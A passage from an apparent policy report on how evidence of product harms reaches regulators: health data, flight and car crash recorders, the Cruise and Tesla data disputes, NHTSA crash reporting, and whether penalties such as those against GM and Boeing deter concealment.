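| Court discovery | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, with copies for the other side | The other side's experts | Often nobody without consent or a judge's order | 1 |
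| Freedom-of-information request | Mostly the manufacturer | Regulator | Whoever asked | Whoever asked | 3 |
| Whistleblower | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Employee or investigators | Whoever receives the evidence | 2 |

A high score does not guarantee prompt publication, as Graham found. Evidence from a low-scoring source can still be strong. Legal discovery scores lowest, but it produced the clearest proof of what Merck had calculated.

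### When independent data mislead

Doctors choose which drugs the patients in health records take, so patients on one drug may differ from those on another before treatment starts. Suppose 1 percent of healthy patients and 4 percent of frail ones have a heart attack each year, whichever drug they take. If half the people on drug A are frail but only a tenth of those on drug B, the rates will be 2.5 and 1.3 percent, and drug A will falsely appear to nearly double the risk. Researchers can adjust for this problem, called confounding, only if the records show which patients are frail.

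Confounding can also hide a danger. In the Kaiser data, the celecoxib patients started with more heart trouble, so the odds ratio for Vioxx against celecoxib was only 1.32 before adjustment and 1.59 after. Kaiser's files did not record smoking or aspirin use reliably, so the researchers telephoned 817 of the comparison patients and found no important differences in either between users of the different drugs.

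Sentinel's pilot version may have given false reassurance about dabigatran, a blood thinner that had attracted many reports of bleeding. In *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*, Southworth, Reichman and Unger (2013) found no more bleeding than with the older drug warfarin, but they did not adjust for differences between the patients. Two years later, Graham led a study of elderly Medicare patients that made this adjustment and found 28 percent more major stomach and bowel bleeding on dabigatran than on warfarin, but fewer strokes and deaths.

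Critics of independent analysis have a stronger case in rosiglitazone. GSK's large RECORD trial compared the drug with standard diabetes drugs, and the Duke Clinical Research Institute later reviewed the data. AJMC's *FDA Lifts Avandia Restrictions but Most Find Action Moot* says that Duke confirmed the absence of a serious heart risk, while noting problems in the trial's design. The FDA relaxed its restrictions in 2013, saying that the data "do not confirm the signal" from 2007, as quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2014). It removed the last special conditions two years later (FDA, 2015).

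GSK eventually let outside researchers apply for its patient records. Wallach, Wang and colleagues obtained records of 21,156 patients from 33 trials for *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020).

| Outcome on rosiglitazone | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, summaries (2007) | 1.43 | 1.03 to 1.98 |
| Heart attack, patient records (2020) | 1.17 | 0.92 to 1.51 |
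| Heart attack, patient records plus other trials (2020) | 1.09 | 0.88 to 1.35 |
| Heart failure, patient records (2020) | 1.54 | 1.14 to 2.09 |

The 2007 paper may therefore have greatly overstated the risk of heart attacks, and some patients may have given up a useful drug because of it. But the estimate from patient records is compatible both with no extra heart attacks and with the original 43 percent increase. The increase in heart failure is much clearer, though regulators had warned of it before 2007.

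One problem with the 2007 data was that they were not independent enough. When Wallach and colleagues reanalysed the evidence thirteen years after the alarm, they could compare the patient records with GSK's summaries for 29 trials. In 26 of them, the records contained more heart attacks, which anyone working from the summaries would have missed. The number of events was also small, and *Rosiglitazone* (Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari, 2009) warned that reasonable statistical methods give different answers in such cases. The FDA could see study reports that the public could not, and it could have pressed GSK in 2007 to give outside analysts the patient records.

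### Records that somebody already kept

The Kaiser study, the Australian registry and Sentinel all depended on outcomes that others had recorded for their own purposes before anyone suspected the product. Kaiser kept records to treat its members, surgeons to learn which joints lasted, and insurers to pay bills. The harm was also easy to recognise, since a heart attack or a failed hip usually sends the patient to hospital.

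Many dangerous faults are hard to detect in outside data. A death from a failed Guidant defibrillator could look like ordinary heart disease. Such failures were also rare. At the rate Guidant had seen, a health plan with 500 of the devices would have expected one failure at most. Airlines did not know MCAS existed, so they had no reason to record how it behaved. Outsiders have a similar problem with AI models when only the developer holds the usage logs.

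Researchers caught Volkswagen without relying on existing records because they could measure the cars' emissions themselves. This method works when a fault occurs often and in public, so road tests could not have found the fault in Takata's airbags.

Detecting harms that are rare or slow to appear requires data collection to start early. Australia's registry reached national coverage in January 2003, the year surgeons there began implanting the ASR hip, and listed the hip as an outlier in 2007. A registry started in 2008 would have had no record of the first five years of operations.

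## Mandated recorders and data the manufacturer keeps

Health plans and registries can show that a product is hurting people, but not what it was doing just before an injury. A recorder built into the product can show that if the rules governing it are good enough. The rules must specify what the device records, so that the manufacturer cannot leave out unfavorable measurements, and in what format, so that investigators can compare accidents. The recording must survive the accident and resist tampering. Investigators must be able to read it without the manufacturer's permission, and someone other than the manufacturer must have custody of it afterwards.

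### Flight recorders

Airliners come closest to meeting all these conditions. They carry one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound. American rules require a modern airliner's data recorder to store 88 kinds of measurement, including airspeed, control movements and the position of the stabiliser, and specify how accurate and how frequent each must be. The data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours. Its memory sits in an armoured case built to withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. Airlines must keep the documents that explain how to turn the raw data into readable values.

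Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the 1944 treaty behind most international aviation rules, sets out who controls the evidence after a crash. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation, takes control of the wreckage and has the recorders read without delay, abroad if it lacks a suitable laboratory. The countries that designed and built the aircraft may send representatives, who usually bring engineers from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore helps interpret the recording but does not decide whether anyone sees it.

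This arrangement worked well after the Lion Air crash. Divers found the data recorder within three days, and Indonesian investigators published its traces within a month. The traces showed that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees and that the pilots had fought the repeated nose-down commands. After the second crash, Ethiopia sent the recorders to France instead of the United States, where Boeing is based. Evidence of why Boeing had relied on a single sensor and what it had told the FAA came from e-mails, test records and testimony, because no flight recorder could show either.

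Flight recorders can also lose evidence. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and it recorded over the event because nobody switched it off in time. Congress has since ordered a move to 25-hour recorders. Longer recordings capture more of the pilots' private conversation, which is one reason Annex 13 restricts their release.

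### Crash recorders in cars

An event data recorder, part of the module that controls a car's airbags, stores a few seconds of data around a crash. Carmakers began using these recorders in the early 1990s to study how their airbags performed, and later added data from before the impact, according to NHTSA's *Background information regarding Toyota EDRs* (2011). NHTSA set a common standard in *Event Data Recorders* (2006), known as Part 563 after its place in the federal regulations.

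Part 563 lists 15 items that every recorder must store. They include the car's speed, how far the throttle was open, whether the brake was on, whether the driver wore a seat belt, when the front airbags fired and how sharply the car slowed. If the airbags fire, the recorder must lock the data so that a later bump cannot overwrite them. The manufacturer must ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is on sale within 90 days of the car's first sale. The data must survive standard crash tests, but not fire or water. Some readings can mislead even when the recorder works properly. For example, most cars calculate speed from how fast the wheels turn, so the recorded speed can be far too low if the wheels lock in a skid.

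Recorder data can be evidence of a faulty throttle or of a driver's speeding. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the car's owner, or to the lessee if the car is leased. Other people can retrieve them only with consent, with a court order or under a few other exceptions, such as safety research that does not identify the owner or the car. An injured owner can have the recorder read without asking the manufacturer, but a pedestrian hit by the car may have to go to court.

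The American standard applies only if the manufacturer chooses to fit a recorder. Over 99 percent of vehicles have one, according to an estimate that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety gave NHTSA. But because recorders are optional, carmakers had some leverage when the agency tried to lengthen the recording.

The 2006 rule required two readings a second for the five seconds before a crash. At 60 mph, a car travels 440 feet in five seconds and 44 feet between readings. A later study found that five seconds was often too short to show what led to a crash at an intersection or why a car had left the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) therefore extended the period to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second. The new record has 20 times as many readings and should capture up to 95 percent of the stages of crossing an intersection, including whether the driver rolled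 through a stop sign.

Carmakers were due to comply with the change from September 2027. Their trade association said that some models would need extensive redesign, and that makers might switch off the recorders, as the law allowed, until the redesign was finished. NHTSA delayed the change in *Event Data Recorders* (2026), partly to avoid losing the data altogether. A quarter of each large maker's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031.

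Suppliers had a real engineering problem, because a longer recording may need more backup power to finish saving if the crash cuts the electricity. However, NHTSA had estimated the cost at only $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that full compliance would come more than a decade after the deadline Congress had set for the rule. NHTSA could not say how many lives might be lost because of the delay, since it had never been able to estimate how many the better data would save.

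The European Union has required recorders in new types of car since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The recorders cover the five seconds before a crash. European law bars them from storing information that identifies the car or its owner, and lets national authorities use the data only for accident research and analysis. These rules protect drivers' privacy better than the American ones do, but they may make the recordings less useful to people suing a manufacturer.

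### What the recorders settled at Toyota

By early 2010, thousands of drivers had complained that their Toyotas sped up on their own. Toyota had recalled millions of cars because the accelerator pedal could stick or get trapped by a floor mat, but critics suspected a fault in the electronic throttle.

Investigators had struggled with such complaints for years, because a wreck rarely shows which pedal the driver pressed. In 2003 a car drove through a farmers' market in Santa Monica, California, and killed ten people. Federal accident investigators took 13 months to conclude that the driver had pressed the accelerator by mistake, and they recommended that NHTSA require recorders in all new cars.

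Many Toyotas already had recorders, but NHTSA had no way to read them until early 2010. According to NHTSA (2011), Toyota maintained that it had only one reader in North America, a prototype. Toyota supplied the agency with ten readers by mid-April but did not put them on sale. Anyone could already buy a kit that read many Chrysler, Ford and General Motors recorders.

From March to August 2010, NHTSA staff inspected 58 Toyotas that had reportedly crashed after accelerating unintentionally.

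| What NHTSA found | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| The driver had pressed the wrong pedal | 39 |
| The incident was not unintended acceleration | 12 |
| Something had trapped the accelerator pedal | 1 |
| No usable recorder data | 6 |

Data from three-quarters of the 52 cars with usable records pointed to driver error, and none pointed to the electronics. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota data recorders reveal no new causes of sudden acceleration* (2010) reported that most recorders showed no braking before impact. If a driver had braked hard while the engine raced, the brake-light switch should have registered it. Toyota said its own evaluations had also found trapped pedals and drivers who had pressed the wrong pedal. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, NASA engineers who examined the throttle system for NHTSA found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended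 accelerations.

This is good evidence about those crashes, but NHTSA did not choose the 58 cars at random. It looked only for recent crashes that its staff could easily reach and that were hard enough to trigger the recorder. A car that surged and stopped without hitting anything would have left no recording.

The readings were also easy to misinterpret. Toyota's recorders took only one reading a second and stored two or three incidents, overwriting the oldest unless the airbags had fired. In some models, unused memory held default values of 6,000 rpm and 78.3 mph. An investigator who did not know this could have mistaken a blank record for proof of a runaway car.

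NHTSA compared the recordings with the physical evidence from each crash and with independent instruments on a test track, and it had "high confidence" in them. But Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a firm that has done research for lawyers suing carmakers, listed the recorder data among the inquiry's deficiencies. No reader for Toyota's proprietary system was on sale, so outside experts could not easily test a recorder themselves to settle doubts about the data, which largely favoured Toyota.

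Older cars could not provide this evidence. The Camry, one of Toyota's best-selling models, stored no pre-crash data until the 2007 model year. In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota responsible for a fatal crash involving a 2005 Camry, after a software expert testified about faults in its throttle code. The jurors had evidence from skid marks and testimony, but no recording of how the driver used the pedals.

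### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Many newer cars also send operating data, called telemetry, to the manufacturer, which holds and controls it. Telemetry can include video and a log of what the car's software detected and decided, so it is often far more informative than a crash recorder.

| | Flight recorder | Crash recorder in an American car | Telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what it contains | Regulator | Regulator sets a minimum | Maker |
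| Who can read it | Accident investigators | Anyone with legal access and a commercial tool | Maker |
| Who controls it after a crash | Investigating authority | Car's owner or lessee | Maker |
| How much it keeps from before a crash | 25 hours of flight data | 5 seconds, rising to 20 | Whatever the maker chooses |

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, and its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. According to Cruise, the taxi then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

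A standard crash recorder would have missed the dragging, because Part 563 requires very little data beyond the first fraction of a second of an impact. Cruise had video of the dragging, and many of its staff knew about it by the next morning, but the company left it out of its first reports to NHTSA. Cruise did mention it in the report it filed after 30 days (Smith, 2024).

Cruise also played the video to regulators in meetings. Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) describes the findings of Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Even when the video played in full, Cruise's staff never said that the car was dragging the woman. They preferred to let the "video speak for itself", although two people familiar with the video said the dragging was easy to miss. Cruise gave journalists an incomplete version because it was fixated on showing that the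 other driver was to blame.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that nobody at Cruise had intended to deceive regulators. It attributed the omissions to technical trouble, poor leadership and bad judgement, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Smith noted that the firm's clients included both General Motors and Cruise, and that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. In a November 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation, which is hard to reconcile with a purely accidental omission. If NHTSA had been able to download the car's video itself, it would have depended much less on what Cruise's staff chose to point out.

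### The lost snapshot in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S drove off the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had looked away to pick up his phone. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post article by Thadani and Siddiqui, covers the dispute over the car's data.

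Immediately after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", which included what its cameras had detected. Tesla's system confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the computer containing the snapshot. Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

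Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 the lawyers recovered the computers from the police, and Tesla suggested switching on the relevant one to see what was on it. The lawyers' expert, a hacker known online as greentheonly, refused because starting the computer could trigger an update and destroy the evidence. He worked from a copy of its memory instead, and within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

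Tesla then said that the snapshot had been on its servers all along, although one of its engineers testified that somebody had probably deleted the central copy. The company's lawyer called its handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. He said Tesla would never have hidden the snapshot, because it showed that the driver had time to react. The victims' lawyers thought too much had gone wrong with the data for the failures to be accidental. Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had acted intentionally, but she ordered it to reimburse the cost of recovering the data.

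Both sides used the snapshot at the trial. The car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away while planning a path through the spot where the couple stood. The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have warned the driver that the road was ending. At 60 mph, a car covers 116 feet in about 1.3 seconds, which supports their point that a warning needed to come earlier. But as Tesla argued, an attentive driver could have seen the danger well before then, because signs and reflectors marked the end of the road.

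In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked for a new trial, calling the dispute over the data an "irrelevant issue", and later appealed. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and several business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. The appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

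The victims' lawyers recovered the data only because the police had kept the computers for five years and a specialist knew how to read them. The specialist says Tesla has since tightened access and he could not recover such data after a crash today. An ordinary crash recorder would not have been a substitute, because Part 563 does not require it to store what a car's cameras detected, or even whether the driver or the software was in control. During the 2026 rulemaking, a group from the engineering association IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt a standard for logging whether a person or the software was driving. The agency declined because this went beyond its proposal, though it is taking part in international talks that may lead to such a requirement.

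### Crash reports for automated driving

A standing NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automation since 2021. It covers Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time. The order applies if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company cannot avoid reporting just because the driver took over at the last moment.

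NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets a stricter reporting trigger than the one for safety defects, which usually depends on the manufacturer's own determination. The deadline runs from when the company receives notice of a crash from any source, including a news story, even if it has not verified the facts. A company that doesn't know all the details must report what it has and update the report later.

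The government relaxed the order's requirements in 2025, though some observers had expected a repeal, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Since June 2025 companies have had five days to report a serious crash, while the old version required some reports within one day, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. Serious crashes include those that kill somebody, send somebody to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. A tow-away alone now triggers a report for automated driving systems but not for Level 2 systems. Companies report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

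The order lets companies ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had redacted the written account in 99.9 percent of its driver-assistance reports. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted it in almost none of theirs.

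Tesla had filed nearly 4,000 reports, about 85 percent of the industry's total, but that does not prove that its systems are more dangerous. Lambert believes Teslas drive more miles with driver assistance on than any other make, and telemetry alerts Tesla to crashes that another company might never hear about.

The redactions hide the accounts from the public but not from NHTSA. This partial disclosure still prevents outsiders from learning much about individual crashes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas with driver assistance on were stationary in live traffic lanes. The public versions of the reports do not say why the cars had stopped.

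The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the crash records, and Tesla tried to block the lawsuit. Tesla argues that competitors could use the details to judge how well each version of its software works, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. In 2026 a federal judge largely agreed with Tesla. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that releasing the accounts and version numbers would cause competitive harm, but found that NHTSA had not shown the same for the field on operating conditions.

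Tesla has been more open about its robotaxis. In May 2026, Electrek reported that the company had refiled its reports on 17 robotaxi crashes without redacting the written accounts. At least two of the cars had crashed while a remote operator was driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Readers of the redacted reports could have blamed the software for those crashes.

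In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA why it allowed Tesla's redactions. In their letter, published by Markey's office (2026), they also criticized the order for not requiring companies to report how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. They warned that telemetry can miss the worst crashes, because an impact that destroys the car's communication system may leave the manufacturer with no data.

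The senators also criticise how Tesla calculates its own safety statistics. Tesla counts a crash against its Full Self-Driving system only if the system was on in the five seconds before the crash, while NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. If the system steers a car out of its lane and the driver takes over but crashes eight seconds later, Tesla may have to report the crash to NHTSA but can leave it out of its public statistics.

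## Penalties for late or false reporting and whether they deter

Regulators who cannot read a company's records can still punish it for hiding what is in them. The threat of punishment deters a company only if it expects to lose more by hiding a problem than by reporting it.

### When hiding a fault pays

Gary Becker set out the basic economic model in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In this model, a penalty deters concealment only when the penalty multiplied by the chance that investigators catch the company is greater than the company's gain from concealment.

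Suppose a carmaker can save $400 million by delaying a recall, regulators have a 20 percent chance of finding out, and the law caps the penalty at $35 million. The expected penalty is only $7 million. The penalty would have to exceed $2 billion ($400 million divided by 0.2) to deter the delay. Better detection alone would not deter it, because a company that was certain to be caught would still pay $35 million and keep $365 million.

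Exposure usually costs a company more than the fine. Suppose exposure also brought $2.5 billion in lawsuits and lost sales that a prompt recall would have avoided. The expected loss would then be about $507 million, and the company would do better to report the fault. Lawsuits can therefore deter concealment where a capped fine cannot, but only if injured people learn that the product caused their injuries.

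The model also treats a company as a single person doing a calculation. But a manager who delays a recall may earn a bonus this year and leave before anybody notices. There is no reliable figure for p either, because nobody can count the faults that companies successfully hide.

### What the companies paid

Prosecutors often announce a single total that combines punishment with compensation. The table separates them.

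| Company | Offence | Fines, penalties and forfeitures | Compensation and civil settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidant | Misleading the FDA and failing to submit a labelling change (misdemeanours) | $296 million | About $240 million to patients; $30 million civil settlement |
| Merck | Promoting Vioxx for an unapproved use (misdemeanour) | $321.6 million | $4.85 billion to people who sued; $628.4 million to federal and state governments |
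| Takata | Wire fraud; late and incomplete reporting (civil) | $25 million fine; $70 million civil penalty | $850 million to carmakers; $125 million to injured people |
| Honda | Failing to report deaths, injuries and warranty claims (civil) | $70 million | None in the settlement |
| Toyota | Wire fraud (charge deferred); late recalls (civil) | $1.2 billion forfeiture; over $66 million in civil penalties | None in the agreement |
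| General Motors | Hiding a defect and wire fraud (charges deferred); late recall (civil) | $900 million forfeiture; $35.4 million in civil penalties | $575 million to settle most civil suits |
| Cruise | False report to NHTSA (charge deferred); incomplete crash reports (civil) | $500,000 fine; $1.5 million civil penalty | Undisclosed sum to the pedestrian |
| Boeing | Conspiracy to defraud the United States (charge dismissed) | $487.2 million, half in 2021 and half under a 2025 agreement | $1.77 billion to airlines; $944.5 million to families |

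No court convicted an individual in any of these eight cases. A jury acquitted Boeing's Mark Forkner. American prosecutors also charged three Takata executives, but they have not stood trial in the United States.

The largest totals are a poor measure of punishment for withholding evidence. Only $25 million of Takata's $1 billion was a fine, according to the Justice Department's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*. Merck pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*, so its criminal fine did not punish how it counted deaths. Its separate civil settlement did cover alleged misleading statements about the drug's heart risks, but Merck's general counsel told Pharmaceutical Processing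 World that the company had "acted responsibly and in good faith".

Honda was penalized only for reporting failures. Half of its $70 million penalty was for failing to report 1,729 deaths and injuries, or about $20,000 for each incident. Cruise paid far less, but three weeks after the crash California also suspended its permits to run driverless cars, a greater loss than the money. California did so partly because the state's motor vehicle department said Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

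Toyota's is a rare case in which a document records the estimated gain from withholding evidence. In 2007 the company persuaded NHTSA to accept a recall of 55,000 floor mats and no cars, without sharing internal findings that the design of some models made it easier for a mat to trap the accelerator. According to the Justice Department, Toyota staff noted that a recall of the pedals would have cost "upwards of $100 million +". Toyota later forfeited $1.2 billion, about twelve times that amount, so a penalty of that size would deter a similar decision if the chance of detection were above roughly 8 percent. However, the charge concerned misleading statements in 2009 and 2010, after a crash that killed a family of four. Nobody at Toyota could have predicted such a large penalty in 2007, because no carmaker had ever paid one.

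### General Motors and the capped fine

General Motors (GM) built millions of small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock or a heavy key ring could move it out of the "run" position, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. Juneau Empire's *GM will pay $900M over deadly ignition switch scandal* (2015) cites evidence that GM's lawyers and engineers had concealed the problem for nearly a decade. A law firm that GM hired found no deliberate cover-up and blamed incompetence and neglect. GM dismissed 15 employees.

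NHTSA fined GM in May 2014, before the full extent of the harm from its faulty ignition switch was known. At the time, 13 deaths had been identified. By September 2015, the Juneau Empire was reporting at least 169 deaths linked to the switch, while GM's compensation fund eventually accepted 124 death claims.

GM was fined $35 million, the legal maximum, for failing to report the defect within five working days. The fine equaled about two hours of revenue, based on the $37.4 billion GM took in that quarter.

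In the criminal case, GM agreed in September 2015 to forfeit a much larger sum, $900 million, and admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect from the spring of 2012 until about February 2014, according to *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*. Prosecutors can obtain larger sums because the civil cap does not apply to them, but they have to prove a crime, which is much harder than proving that a report was late.

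The Obama administration wanted to raise the civil cap to $300 million, according to the Department of Transportation (2015). Congress set it at $105 million, and inflation adjustments had raised that to about $139 million by 2025. In the earlier example, even with a $300 million cap, the expected penalty would be $60 million, compared with a gain of $400 million.

After the GM scandal, carmakers across the industry recalled about 64 million vehicles in the United States in 2014, nearly three times as many as in 2013, and more than 50 million in each of the next two years. NHTSA imposed over $126 million in civil penalties in 2014, more than it had collected in all its previous years.

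The penalties can't be credited with all of these recalls. GM alone recalled about 27 million of those vehicles, many of them before it paid any penalty, and Takata's airbags added millions more. Carmakers were also facing congressional hearings and hostile news coverage. Some may have started recalling cars for faults they would previously have kept quiet about, but the recall totals don't show how many did.

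### From deferred prosecution to dismissal at Boeing

In January 2021 federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy over the 737 MAX and agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met the terms of their agreement. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the $2.5 billion settlement. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee that had investigated the aircraft, called the deal "a slap on the wrist" that would do little to deter crime, according to Michigan Public's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 Billion Settlement Over Deadly 737 Max Crashes*. Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, said the settlement was substantial and acknowledged how the company had fallen short.

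In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme for preventing and detecting fraud. Boeing said it had complied, but it had agreed in 2021 that the department alone would decide that.

That July Boeing agreed to plead guilty and pay the maximum fine of $487.2 million, with credit for what it had already paid. The law allowed a fine of twice the gain from the crime, and according to the Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024), both sides put Boeing's gain at $243.6 million. The law also allows a fine of twice the loss, and the families' lawyer had asked for nearly $25 billion on that basis, counting the 346 deaths.

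Boeing's 2021 penalty equaled the agreed gain, so it would have deterred nobody who saw any chance of escaping detection. The maximum fine, at twice the gain, deters only if detection is more likely than not. Boeing lost far more in other ways, and estimated in January 2020 that the grounding of the MAX would cost it over $18 billion. But the prospect of those losses could have influenced only employees who thought the aircraft might crash.

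Judge Reed O'Connor, who had said that Boeing's crime might be the deadliest corporate crime in American history, rejected the plea deal in December 2024, partly because it gave Boeing a veto over the choice of an independent monitor. He later set a trial date, but in May 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute. Its *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) required Boeing to pay the second $243.6 million penalty, give the families another $444.5 million and spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety, including what it had spent since July 2024. The appeals court later described the deal as $1.1 billion in fines, although the penalty was less than a quarter of that total.

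Boeing also had to report any evidence that its employees had defrauded a regulator or an airline, and to hire a compliance consultant of its choice instead of accepting a monitor. According to Fortune (2025), prosecutors said that families of 110 victims either supported resolving the case before trial or did not oppose the agreement. Other families fought it in court.

O'Connor granted the dismissal in November 2025 but said he disagreed with it. He wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" to protect people who fly. He called the department's fear of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing had already signed a confession to every element of the charge. Prosecutors had pointed to Forkner's acquittal, but O'Connor replied that Forkner's defence was that he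 was a scapegoat for a wider failure at Boeing, which was consistent with the case against the company. However, precedent allowed him to refuse the dismissal only if the prosecutors had acted in bad faith, and he found that they had not.

Some of the families appealed. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. The court also found that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately in 2025, and that it had no power to review the dismissal itself. The families' lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and was now calling it too late. The court refused a rehearing in May, and its ruling took effect on 18 June 2026,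 according to the Department of Justice. Prosecutors can bring the charge again if Boeing breaks the new agreement, which runs for two years.

### Whether punishment changes what companies do

The broadest review of the evidence is *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), which Sally Simpson and colleagues carried out for the Campbell Collaboration, a research network that publishes systematic reviews. They grouped studies by whether the government had passed a law, punished offenders, inspected or advised companies, or combined several of these. Single approaches mostly had small effects on offending that chance could usually explain, but combinations reduced it.

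This is weak evidence either for or against fines. Few of the studies were experiments. Many compared punished companies with unpunished ones, and regulators tend to punish the worst offenders, who may well offend again. If 30 percent of the punished companies reoffend and only 10 percent of the others break the law, punishment can look harmful even if 50 percent of the punished companies would have reoffended without it. Studies that count offences from enforcement records can also mislead, because an agency that looks harder after a scandal will find more violations even if companies are behaving better. The review also combined many kinds of corporate crime, so it provides little evidence about safety reporting in particular.

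Studies of workplace safety have better designs. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson 2012) compared California workplaces that inspectors had chosen at random with similar workplaces that were not inspected, and found that injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected sites. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) studied the effect of publicity, using the federal workplace safety agency's practice of issuing a press release only when a fine exceeded a set amount. Publicity about one employer led others nearby to commit far fewer violations, and Johnson estimated that a single press release had the same effect as 210 inspections. Both studies concern dangerous workplaces, not hidden data, but they suggest that companies respond to inspection and bad publicity even when fines are modest.

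The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examined which facilities did so, and found that they were more likely to disclose if the agency had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. Inspectors do not choose sites at random, though, so these facilities may have had more violations to disclose. Becton Dickinson's late device reports fit the same pattern, since the company reviewed its service records after an inspection.

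The car industry offers a less encouraging example. In January 2015, Honda received a record $70 million fine for failing to report deaths and injuries since 2003. Fiat Chrysler had failed to report them over the same period, and Honda's well-publicised fine should have prompted it to check. But it still hadn't found its failure when NHTSA noticed a discrepancy in its data that July. The company then investigated and also paid $70 million. One company's delay proves little about whether penalties deter.

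### The case against very large fines

If regulators catch one offender in five, the fine must be at least five times the offender's gain to meet the deterrence condition. The offender who is caught is therefore punished partly for what the other four did. That is hard to defend when the offence may have been a mistake, as many of Honda's omissions appear to have been.

Fines can also fall on the wrong people. Boston Scientific bought Guidant in 2006, after Guidant had concealed the defibrillator failures, so Boston Scientific's shareholders bore the cost of the 2011 sentence. Investors who expect to bear such fines may pay less for a company with a doubtful safety record, which gives its current owners some reason to make sure it reports honestly. But investors can do this only if they know about the problem the company is trying to hide.

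Some companies cannot pay a large fine. Takata filed for bankruptcy in June 2017, four months after its sentencing, mainly because of the cost of recalls. A fine of several billion dollars would have taken money from injured people and from carmakers trying to replace the airbags. Prosecutors may also hesitate to seek a conviction that would do wider damage. According to Michigan Public, a conviction would have barred Boeing, a major defence contractor, from future government contracts.

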